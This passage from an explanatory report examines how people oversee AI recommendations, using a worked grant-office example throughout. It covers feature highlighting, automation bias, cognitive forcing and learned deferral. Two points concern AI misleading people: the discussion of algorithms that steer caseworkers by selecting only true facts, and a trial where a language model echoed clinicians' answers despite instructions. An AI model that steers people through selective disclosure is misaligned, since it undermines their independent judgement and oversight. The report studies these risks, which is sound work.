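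### Choosing which facts a busy person sees

Showing evidence still requires choosing which evidence to show. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the assistant chose the quotations. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this choice mathematically. In its model, an algorithm has the whole file, but the reader has time for only a few facts. The algorithm picks those facts, which may differ from case to case, and the reader guesses the rest and decides.

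The best selection of facts depends on whether the reader considers why the algorithm chose them. Guo and Spiess call readers naive if they take the facts at face value, and sophisticated if they also draw conclusions from the algorithm's choice.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows the difference. A household has a monthly income of either £1,000 or nothing, and a monthly allowance of either £10 or nothing. All four combinations are equally likely, and the screen can show only one of the two amounts. Suppose the software shows the allowance when the household has exactly one of the two, and the income otherwise. A caseworker who knows this rule can always work out both amounts. For example, "allowance: £10" means that there is no income. A caseworker who doesn't think about the rule learns nothing about income when the screen shows the allowance, which happens in half of all cases.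 They then guess the average income, £500, and are wrong by £500.

For the second caseworker, the software should always show the income, so that he has to guess only the allowance, with an error of £5. But the first caseworker, who could have known both facts, then has to guess the allowance too. Guo and Spiess prove that designing for the wrong kind of reader can do arbitrarily large harm, whichever kind the software was designed for.

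They recommend designing for the naive reader. The ideal rule for a sophisticated reader can be strange, and finding it is NP-hard even when the screen has room for only one fact, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. For a naive reader, the software can try every combination of facts if the list is short. A quicker method is to keep adding the fact that most reduces the reader's error, and to stop when the next fact would increase it.

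A true statement can increase the error in a person's estimates. Suppose that no one can receive both benefit A and benefit B, and that receiving A, receiving B and receiving neither are equally likely. A caseworker who knows nothing else gives each benefit a one-in-three chance. If the applicant receives neither, the true statement "does not receive A" lowers the caseworker's estimate for A to zero but raises the estimate for B to one half. The total squared error rises from 2/9 to 1/4. Statements of this kind still reduce the error on average across applicants.

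Guo and Spiess tested their methods on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, using a simulated naive reader instead of human participants. The reader estimated a home's value and its other characteristics from the facts shown. The error was scaled so that it equaled 1 when the reader saw no facts. Showing the same ten facts for every home reduced the error to 0.39. Choosing ten facts separately for each home reduced it to 0.16, which was better than showing all 43 available facts (0.24). With no limit on the number of facts, the method that stops early typically showed 25 and reduced the error to 0.13.

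When the algorithm chose which of the 43 facts to show, it measured the reader's error against the home's recorded value, which the reader could not see. It could therefore pick the facts that would lead the reader to that value. An office doesn't know the right answer when a new application arrives, so its software would have to use the model's own estimate instead, and the advantage over showing all 43 facts could shrink or disappear.

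### How true facts can steer a decision

The housing simulation also shows why selecting facts is not neutral. The algorithm never stated a home's value, but the facts it selected brought the reader close to the value the algorithm already had. If that value had been wrong, the same method would have picked true facts that misled the reader.

Suppose the model in the grant office gives an eligible family a score of 0.05, and the software highlights the facts that best account for that score. The caseworker sees a second car and a refused application from last year, but not the letter in the file about a lost job. The highlighted facts are all accurate, and the caseworker refuses the grant, believing that the decision was their own. An office that tracked only how often staff overrode the model would miss its influence here, because the model made no recommendation to override.

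Guo and Spiess reasonably argue that highlighting has an advantage over a summary written by a language model, since a summary may contain invented facts and a highlighted entry is really in the file. They also acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive people by leaving out what matters most. But highlighting can also mislead people unintentionally, if the model is wrong and its estimate guides the selection.

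So giving a person information preserves their judgement only in part. They still set the standard of proof and can still reject what the facts seem to suggest. But to notice a bad selection of facts, they need access to the rest of the file and time to look at it. The software could also show the strongest facts on both sides, but the debate in Jain and colleagues' experiment suggests that a long two-sided display may have no effect.

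The right selection of information can also depend on what the person already knows. Guo and Spiess prove that a designer can safely assume sophisticated readers have no outside knowledge, because extra knowledge can only reduce their expected error. The proof fails for naive readers, so a caseworker who has spoken to the applicant may need a different selection from one who has only the form.

### Finding the step where information helps

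A designer has to find where in the work information would be useful before choosing what to show. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, did this before anyone had built a tool, by studying the hub that sends specialist critical care teams, by helicopter or car, to emergencies anywhere in Wales. Each day, the ambulance service takes nearly 2,000 emergency calls and the hub sends a team to about 15 incidents. Two people usually run it on 12-hour shifts: a critical care clinician and an allocator, who helps coordinate the teams.

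A researcher spent more than 50 hours observing the hub and about as long in meetings and discussions, then recorded staff interactions in detail for another 22 hours. Staff turned out to make at least three decisions in handling calls, though the process looks like one decision from outside. They first decide whether to open a call on the list and view its details. They then decide whether to find out more, usually by listening to the call or contacting someone at the scene. Finally, they decide whether to send a team. They open more than half of all calls but follow up only a few, and send a team to fewer than 1%.

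Wilson and colleagues concluded that the first step was the best place for algorithmic help. The list can hold 100 calls at quiet times and 250 at busy ones, but the screen shows fewer than 50. Calls change position as new details arrive, and staff speak to each other or to someone outside about once every two minutes, so they keep losing their place. This step provides little information, but it is all text in one system. Software could point out a call worth opening without interrupting anyone.

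Even here, help can add to staff's work. The hub had once let the ambulance service's call-takers flag calls that might need critical care. The call-takers, most of whom had no clinical training, found such cases hard to recognise. They flagged many calls that didn't need a team and missed many that did. The flags gave hub staff an extra list to check, and the service eventually removed the feature. An algorithm would also have to account for how busy staff are. On a quiet day, they have time to open a borderline call that they would rightly skip on a busy one, so a simple label of "open" or "skip" could not be right for both.

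Staff did not want an algorithm to suggest dispatching a team. They thought they could oversee a suggestion only if they had reviewed the evidence from the call themselves. They also use a lot of information that isn't in any computer system. They know which crew has an equipment problem and which hospital is short of beds that day, and they may hear a baby crying in the background of a call about a choking child and ask whether that is the patient. They also objected to the time it would take to question an algorithm. A colleague can justify a judgement in a few words, but staff expected an algorithm's answers to be long and their own questions to be hard to phrase. Staff were giving opinions about a tool they had only imagined, and a good conversational system might change some of those opinions, but it would still lack any information that nobody had entered.

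The staff wanted any system that suggested a dispatch to show them the evidence they would have gathered themselves. In the theory of Amin and colleagues, this overlap reduces what an algorithm can add, but people need some of it to check a suggestion. The conflict is mild at the first step, because staff can check a suggestion by opening the call.

They can do that only for the calls they open. If software highlighted some calls on a busy shift, staff would probably spend less time on the others. The ordinary ambulance service would still respond to a call the software missed, but the critical care clinician might never read it.

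## Giving the person a recommendation

A caseworker in the grant office who sees only a score of 0.70 has to judge whether it is high enough. When the model gives a recommendation, the office has already made that judgment by setting a threshold, and the caseworker has to decide whether to disagree. The caseworker can agree with one click and no explanation, but disagreeing requires finding a fault in a recommendation that is usually right.

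The model in the example is right in 87.5% of cases, so a caseworker who overrode it at random would, on average, add seven errors for each one removed. Caseworkers improve the results only if they can pick out the wrong recommendations. They can fail by following the algorithm when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by ignoring it when it is right (under-reliance).

### Anchoring and automation bias

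Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or answer on later judgement, and it can also affect which evidence people gather. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. The doctors saw each patient's outcome immediately, but they still gave the drug significantly more often to the "sensitive" patients and struggled to learn that it worked equally well for everyone. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, but the doctors did not realise this.

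Their own choices helped to hide the mistake. A doctor who treats 25 of the 30 "sensitive" patients and 15 of the other 30 will see, on average, 18.5 recoveries in the first group and 13.5 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels. To see that the labels are wrong, the doctor would have to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. Vinas and colleagues attribute the result to several biases acting together, so anchoring is not the only possible cause. The doctors also had no symptoms or history to check the label against. Still, the experiment suggests that feedback may not do much to teach people when an AI is wrong if they rarely go against it and so rarely see what happens when they do.

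Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It produces errors of commission, where people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where they miss what the system misses. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

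| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect without removing it. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the drop comes from losing the help that right suggestions gave. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product a hospital would buy.

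Errors of omission are harder to study because nothing appears on the screen. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, argues that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as active reassurance, and that this effect grows with their trust in the system. The argument is theoretical, but an example shows the danger. Suppose 5% of grant applications contain a serious mistake and the software flags 90% of these, with no false alarms. An unflagged application then has a 0.5% chance of containing a mistake. If the software catches only half the mistakes that self-employed applicants make, the chance for their unflagged applications is 2.6%, about five times as high, but the caseworker sees the same screen.

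### Effort and the recruiter study

Checking a file takes work, and a good recommendation makes that work seem less worthwhile. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this mathematically. In the model, a person can learn the right answer for certain by spending effort *C*, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. The effort is worthwhile only when the AI leaves enough doubt, meaning that the probability it gives lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

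If *C* is 0.1, the grant office's caseworkers will check the 3,000 applications scored 0.30 or 0.70 and accept the recommendation for the other 7,000, which leaves 350 errors. With a useless model that scored every application at 0.475, they would check all 10,000 and make no errors. A more precise AI can therefore lead to less accurate decisions. The caseworkers are not being careless, because skipping 7,000 checks is worth as much to them as 700 correct decisions, and they lose only 350. The office has a problem only if it values correct decisions more than its staff do.

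Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software job that needed mathematics. The CVs described people who had taken an international skills test, so their mathematical ability had been measured. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with one of three AIs, and the instructions stated how accurate the recruiter's AI was. The first 12 CVs were practice, with feedback after each. The main results cover the other 32 CVs and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

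| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per CV | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 20 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

In this study, the one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A second measure weights each decision by the recruiter's stated confidence and runs from 1 to 10. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on it, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls. People often cite the study as proof that a better AI makes people decide worse, but that claim depends on the second measure.

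The evidence on effort is firmer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. Those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the gap reflects extra time spent with the weaker AI. The number of sections that recruiters clicked open did not differ significantly between groups.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the study, Collins (2024) notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. They described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording could have changed how hard the recruiters worked. If it did, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but is more hopeful about the difference in time.

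### Rejecting good advice

The same table also shows under-reliance. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI could have matched its accuracy by accepting all its recommendations, but they overrode about a quarter of them and were right 74% of the time. Collins concludes that an employer should take people out of a simple prediction task like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people who have seen an AI adviser make a mistake may turn to a human adviser, although the AI is usually better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after an error even though the system was still performing as well as expected.

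Visible errors can't fully explain why people reject an AI's recommendations. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, and in practice they saw it give eight correct recommendations in a row. They still wrongly rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, aversion can only improve decisions, because it prompts people to check and a check always finds the right answer. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI, so a recruiter who set aside a good recommendation often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Whether an organisation should worry more about inattention or aversion depends largely on how reliable its staff's own checks are.

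### When and how to show the recommendation

A designer can try to influence these tendencies by choosing when and how to show the recommendation. Each arrangement takes staff time and can waste either the model's recommendation or the caseworker's knowledge.

| Design | Cost in time | Help that can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | Lowest, since staff start from a proposed answer | What caseworkers would have found by looking for themselves |
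| Own answer first | A full judgement in every case, then a second look | The model's, if caseworkers defend their first answer |
| Recommendation on request | Extra time only when somebody asks | The model's, when a caseworker is wrong but sure |
| Recommendation only on disagreement | A full judgement in every case, then a second look at disputed ones | Any warning about mistakes that both make |
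| Default that takes effort to change | Low for accepting, higher for overriding | The caseworker's, when an override seems too much trouble |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the first two designs in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Overall scores averaged 85% when clinicians saw the language model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's treatment, clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

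Cases took an average of 631 seconds when clinicians saw the model's opinion first and 688 seconds when they gave their own first. Some clinicians in the second group skipped the required steps. Without them, the group averaged 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the model's opinion first. After reading the model's opinion, clinicians who answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

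The model was also susceptible to anchoring. In the trial's second arrangement, clinicians pasted their own answers into the system before it gave its opinion. The model's output then included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases that Everett and colleagues sampled, compared with 3% when the model went first, even though its instructions were to disregard the clinician's answers. Because a second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first, an office that has staff answer first should have the model produce its answer before it receives theirs.

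People who answer before seeing a recommendation can still change a right answer to a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Based on the overall figures, such feedback would raise accuracy on balance if the AI were right in more than about a quarter of cases.

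Giving advice only on request saves people time, but those who most need it may not ask. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, let one group of physicians consult GPT-4 as they wished. That group scored 76%, and physicians with only conventional resources scored 74%, no real difference. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Physicians who had access to the model gained little from it, perhaps because they didn't ask, asked badly or didn't believe the answer. Everett's team used the same test cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the clinician's, and the clinicians improved.

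Showing a recommendation only when it differs from the caseworker's decision saves staff the time of reading answers identical to their own. Suppose the grant office's caseworkers are wrong in 1,500 cases, the model is wrong in 1,250, and both are wrong in 800. They will disagree in 1,150 cases, of which the model is right in 700 and the caseworker in 450. The caseworkers must pick the right side in more than 61% of these cases to make fewer errors than the model would alone. Nobody gets a warning about the 800 shared mistakes, and if caseworkers take the lack of a recommendation as confirmation, they may become more certain of those decisions.

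When the recommendation is the default, it takes effect unless the caseworker does something, such as writing a justification. Whether this helps depends on which overrides the extra work discourages. Without this requirement, staff in the earlier example made 400 overrides, 250 right and 150 wrong, and so removed 100 more errors than they added. Suppose the requirement halves the number of overrides. If staff drop mainly the doubtful ones, leaving 150 right and 50 wrong, the net reduction is still 100 errors, with less work. If they drop half of each, it falls to 50. A busy caseworker may well drop the overrides that are hardest to explain on a form, and those aren't necessarily the wrong ones.

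### The case for cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so they think about a case before accepting an answer. Doctors tried it long before AI, using checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, with mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals made fewer errors after training to counter their biases, but medical students trained in forcing strategies did not.

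Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI recommendations. They reasoned that people rarely weigh each recommendation, because this takes effort, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of it. Adding an explanation does not break this habit, since people may take its mere presence as a sign of competence, so something else has to make them think when they decide.

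In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Under the forcing designs, participants had to click to see it, answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table gives the share who identified the right ingredient.

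| Help | All questions | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

On questions the AI got wrong, forcing more than tripled accuracy and reduced the share of people who followed the AI's answer from 64% to 48%. But people without any AI did much better on those questions, and forcing made no real difference to accuracy over all questions. The averages imply that on questions the AI got right, accuracy was roughly 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. So forcing seems to have helped people catch more of the AI's errors but made them benefit less from its correct answers.

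The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over a simple delay. Even a 30-second delay on each of 10,000 applications adds up to 83 hours. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when its suggestion was wrong, so an office that chose the design its staff liked best could pick the one that misleads them most.

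The benefit also differed between people. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among other people, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment (n = 373) on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought.

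### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In a later and harder test, described in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave doctors an AI that got steadily worse. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its accuracy in the experiment was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% on the following sets of ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of a malfunction. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound. The others classified each sound themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

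In the last block, the AI was always wrong. Physicians who saw its answer first gave the right final answer 64.6% of the time, and those who answered before seeing it did so 52.1% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong final answer matched the AI's. Physicians who had already recorded their own judgement still ended up with the AI's answer in almost half the cases. Their initial judgements had not become less accurate over the experiment, so they were changing correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's.

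The physicians' ratings suggest why. As the AI got worse, the group that answered first became less confident in their initial classifications, even though these were as good as before. Confidence had dropped by the third block, but trust in the AI did not drop until the fourth. A physician who hears a normal heartbeat and then reads "abnormal" knows that either they or the AI is wrong, but not which. Many apparently concluded that the mistake was theirs, since the AI's stated accuracy was 96%. At the end, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability unprompted, and 18 reported one when asked directly about changes in the system.

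The experiment does not establish that answering first does harm. Each group had 24 people, and their scores varied widely, so an approximate 95% interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the published spreads, runs from about −2 to 27 points. The two groups' averages over all four blocks were nearly the same. The order of the blocks never changed, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. But the experiment does count against the expectation that an independent first answer will protect people when an AI breaks down. The physicians still gave way after hearing the same sounds and forming their own view.

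The results also don't directly contradict those of Buçinca and colleagues, who pooled three forcing designs and compared them with immediately showing a suggestion with an explanation. The heart-sound AI, by contrast, gave only a label, so physicians who disagreed with it had nothing to examine. Schlicker and colleagues add that having doctors answer first may still be worth the time if it keeps their diagnostic skills in practice.

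### Why more or less trust is not the answer

The same physicians relied on the AI too little at first and too much later. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they must have rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. In later blocks, they accepted so many wrong answers that they did worse than unaided physicians. Either a warning to be sceptical of the AI or encouragement to trust it would have lowered their accuracy in at least one block.

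Signal detection theory, which deals with telling signals from noise, separates two things that "trust" runs together. One is sensitivity, how well a person can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. The other is the criterion, how much doubt it takes before the person overrides. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment in which 290 people looked for themes in text with different kinds of AI help, measured both because a design might change people's criterion without changing their accuracy. Applied to overrides, let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations that staff override and *F* the share of right ones. Then

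sensitivity = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*), and criterion = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

where Z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

The grant office's staff overrode 250 of the 1,250 wrong recommendations and 150 of the 8,750 right ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.3. The table shows what happens if a campaign changes only their criterion, and if they become better at spotting mistakes.

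| Staff | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 250 | 150 | 1,150 |
| More trusting, same sensitivity | 63 | 15 | 1,202 |
| More sceptical, same sensitivity | 625 | 885 | 1,510 |
| Sensitivity raised to 2.0 | 567 | 150 | 833 |

The sceptical staff catch two and a half times as many of the model's errors as before, but the campaign adds 360 errors overall, so an office that counted only the catches would wrongly call it a success. Trusting the model more also makes results slightly worse, because before the campaign the staff already overrode it about as often as their ability to spot its mistakes justified.

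Raising sensitivity means making a wrong recommendation easier to recognise. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In the grant office, if the caseworker sees only a note that the income figure is low, they have to redo the assessment. If they see the income from the form next to the income from the tax record, they can tell in seconds that somebody has entered a monthly amount as an annual one.

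## Letting the algorithm decide some of the cases

Staff who check every recommendation spend most of their time on cases that the algorithm gets right. Selective automation avoids much of this work by letting the algorithm decide the cases where it is likely enough to be right and passing the rest to people. Passing a case to a person is called deferral. An office that uses deferral has to choose what counts as likely enough and know how well people do on the deferred cases.

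### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. According to *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the general form of the rule is that the machine should hand over a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least as large as the loss from handing it over.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the grant office £200 and a human review costs £10. Reviewers phone the applicant, so they make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers in the earlier examples, but they are still wrong in 8% of cases. Sending an application to a person therefore costs 10 + 0.08 × 200 = £26 on average. If the model has a probability *e* of being wrong, letting it decide costs £200*e* on average, so it should decide when *e* is below 26/200, or 13%.

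The model has a 5% chance of being wrong about an application it scores 0.05 or 0.95, and a 30% chance for one it scores 0.30 or 0.70. It should decide the 7,000 applications in the first group, and people should decide the 3,000 in the second.

| Arrangement | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 1,250 | £250,000 |
| People decide everything | 800 | £260,000 |
| The model decides 7,000, people 3,000 | 590 | £148,000 |

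The split does better than either the model or the people alone, and nobody has to merge their own opinion with the model's. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, defines the two figures engineers usually report for such a system. Coverage is the share of cases the algorithm decides, here 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, here 5%. Raising the confidence required for the algorithm to decide a case usually lowers both.

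Neither figure covers the deferred cases. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, argues that a deferral rate can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens after deferral. In the grant office, the 3,000 deferred applications may be hard for people too. If reviewers erred on 25% of them instead of 8%, a review would cost £60 on average, the same as letting the model decide. Above 25%, review would cost more. The office therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the kind of case it will send them, and under working conditions, since their accuracy can change with what the screen shows about the model's output.

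The rule also depends on calibration. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. Small inaccuracies often don't matter, though, because the rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. An application that should score 0.90 but scores 0.95 is treated the same. But if only 85% of the applicants scored 0.95 were eligible, each automatic approval would cost £30 on average, more than a review.

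### Unequal costs

So far both kinds of error have cost £200. Let a wrongful grant still cost £200 but a wrongful refusal cost £*R*. For an applicant with score *p*, the average costs are

- approve: 200(1 − *p*)
- refuse: *Rp*
- send to a person: 10 + 0.08 × [200(1 − *p*) + *Rp*]

if reviewers are equally likely to err on eligible and ineligible applicants. The office chooses whichever is cheapest.

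| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Refuse automatically | Approve automatically | Applications for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | Below 0.13 | Above 0.87 | 3,000 |
| £600 | Below 0.046 | Above 0.75 | 7,000 |
| £2,000 | Below 0.014 | Above 0.51 | 5,000 |

When a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the office should stop automatically refusing the 4,000 applications scored 0.05 and send them to reviewers, who can look for the 200 eligible households among them. When a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad, the office should approve the applications scored 0.70 without review, because reviewers would wrongly refuse too many eligible people.

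The model and its scores are the same in every row, so only the costs determine which applicants are reviewed by a person. As with a single threshold, the people responsible for the scheme have to judge these costs, since the data can't supply them. One way to avoid naming a cost, proposed in *Abstaining Classification*, is to limit the share of eligible applicants and the share of ineligible applicants that the system may defer, but choosing those limits takes a similar judgement. Thresholds chosen by intuition also imply costs, and *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for calculating those costs from the thresholds. With the review costs above, an office that automatically refuses everyone who scores below 0.13 is treating a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful grant.

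### Learning where a particular person is right

The first calculation used a single error rate of 8% for people. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, and they may struggle with the same cases as the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proposes an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system learns from past decisions how likely the person and the model each are to be right on a given case.

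Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the aim in a form that later work has built on. Let *x* be the file, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the algorithm's answer and *m* the person's. The deferral rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the algorithm keeps it. Training should find the *h* and *r* that minimise

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ],

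where E is the average over cases and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the algorithm's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's errors on the cases they receive. The best rule is to defer when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* = *k* | *x*), taken over the possible answers *k*.

In words, a case goes to the person if they are at least as likely as the algorithm to be right on cases like it. Designers can add the cost of a review to the second term. If that whole term is constant, the result is Chow's rule again.

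Suppose the grant office's reviewers tend to misread business accounts and err on 35% of self-employed applicants. Reviewing one of these applicants costs 10 + 0.35 × 200 = £80, while letting the model decide at a 30% chance of error costs 0.30 × 200 = £60. A system that has learned this will let the model decide those cases. That is the right choice given the current reviewers, but the applicants still face a 30% chance of a wrong answer. Teaching reviewers to read business accounts might help these applicants more than any routing rule.

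The system can learn which cases to send to reviewers without having the information the reviewers use. If a phone call usually settles a case about lodgers, reviewers' past decisions on such cases will be right unusually often, and the system can learn to send them more of these cases.

Mozannar and Sontag also train the two parts together. In their illustration, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the algorithm can only separate cases with a straight line. An algorithm trained by itself tries to fit both groups with one line and fits neither. Trained jointly, it leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the smaller one. Since the error count above is hard to minimise directly, they treat "defer" as an extra answer and use a smoother measure that rewards deferring whenever the person was right. They prove that minimising this measure leads to the best rule if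 the model is flexible enough.

The method can also reduce unfairness by sending fewer of a group's cases to staff who are biased against that group. Madras and colleagues found gains in accuracy, fairness or both when decision-makers were biased or inconsistent, but they simulated those decision-makers because real decision records were hard to get.

### Too few records, changing staff and full queues

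To learn where a reviewer is right, the system needs applications for which the grant office has both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. The office knows the correct answer only for applications it has fully investigated, and each reviewer has seen few of those, or none if the reviewer is new.

Several methods from 2025 try to use less data on human decisions or less training. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that learns about each person from a few past decisions and adapts to new staff. Nguyen and colleagues, as summarised in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), estimate missing human decisions during training and control how much work each person receives. The latter paper proposes a method that requires no deferral training and uses conformal prediction, a technique that produces a set of possible answers designed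 to include the right one at a chosen rate.

Simpler rules may also be safer. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) used medical images to compare two learned deferral methods with measures of the model's own uncertainty. Both learned methods at first deferred images that the model had got wrong, but one method's choices got worse after it had deferred about 15% of the images, and the other's after about 40%. Small changes to the threshold sometimes made a system defer every image. An office with few records could reasonably start with Chow's rule and a measured human error rate.

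People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system varies the deferral rule over time by feeding the person's recent record of right and wrong answers into a neural network. It did better than standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. In a real office the record would have gaps, because the system observes a person's accuracy only on cases that it sent them and that somebody later verified. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers pools of experts whose members and skills change.

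A fixed threshold can also send people more cases than they can handle. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that either answers a query or puts it in a queue for experts. Each deferred query adds the cost of the review and the cost of the extra waiting it causes for later queries. The best policy defers only when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the sum of the two, so the threshold depends on the length of the queue. If one more case in the grant office's queue causes £40 worth of delay, sending it to a person costs £66 instead of £26. The model should then decide whenever its chance of error is below 33%, which includes all 3,000 applications that would go to people on a quiet day.

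This may be efficient, but two identical applicants could get different treatment because one applied in a busy week. An office that finds this unacceptable has to hire more reviewers or let people wait.

The system that Saketos and colleagues studied gets evidence of whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the query. If early results make the model look more accurate than it is, the system stops deferring such queries and never gets the evidence to correct the mistake. Their method therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. They prove that the total loss from having to learn grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so the average loss per query shrinks. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking account of the queue made a large difference when experts could not keep up,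 but none when they could. They assume that experts are always right.

### Confident errors

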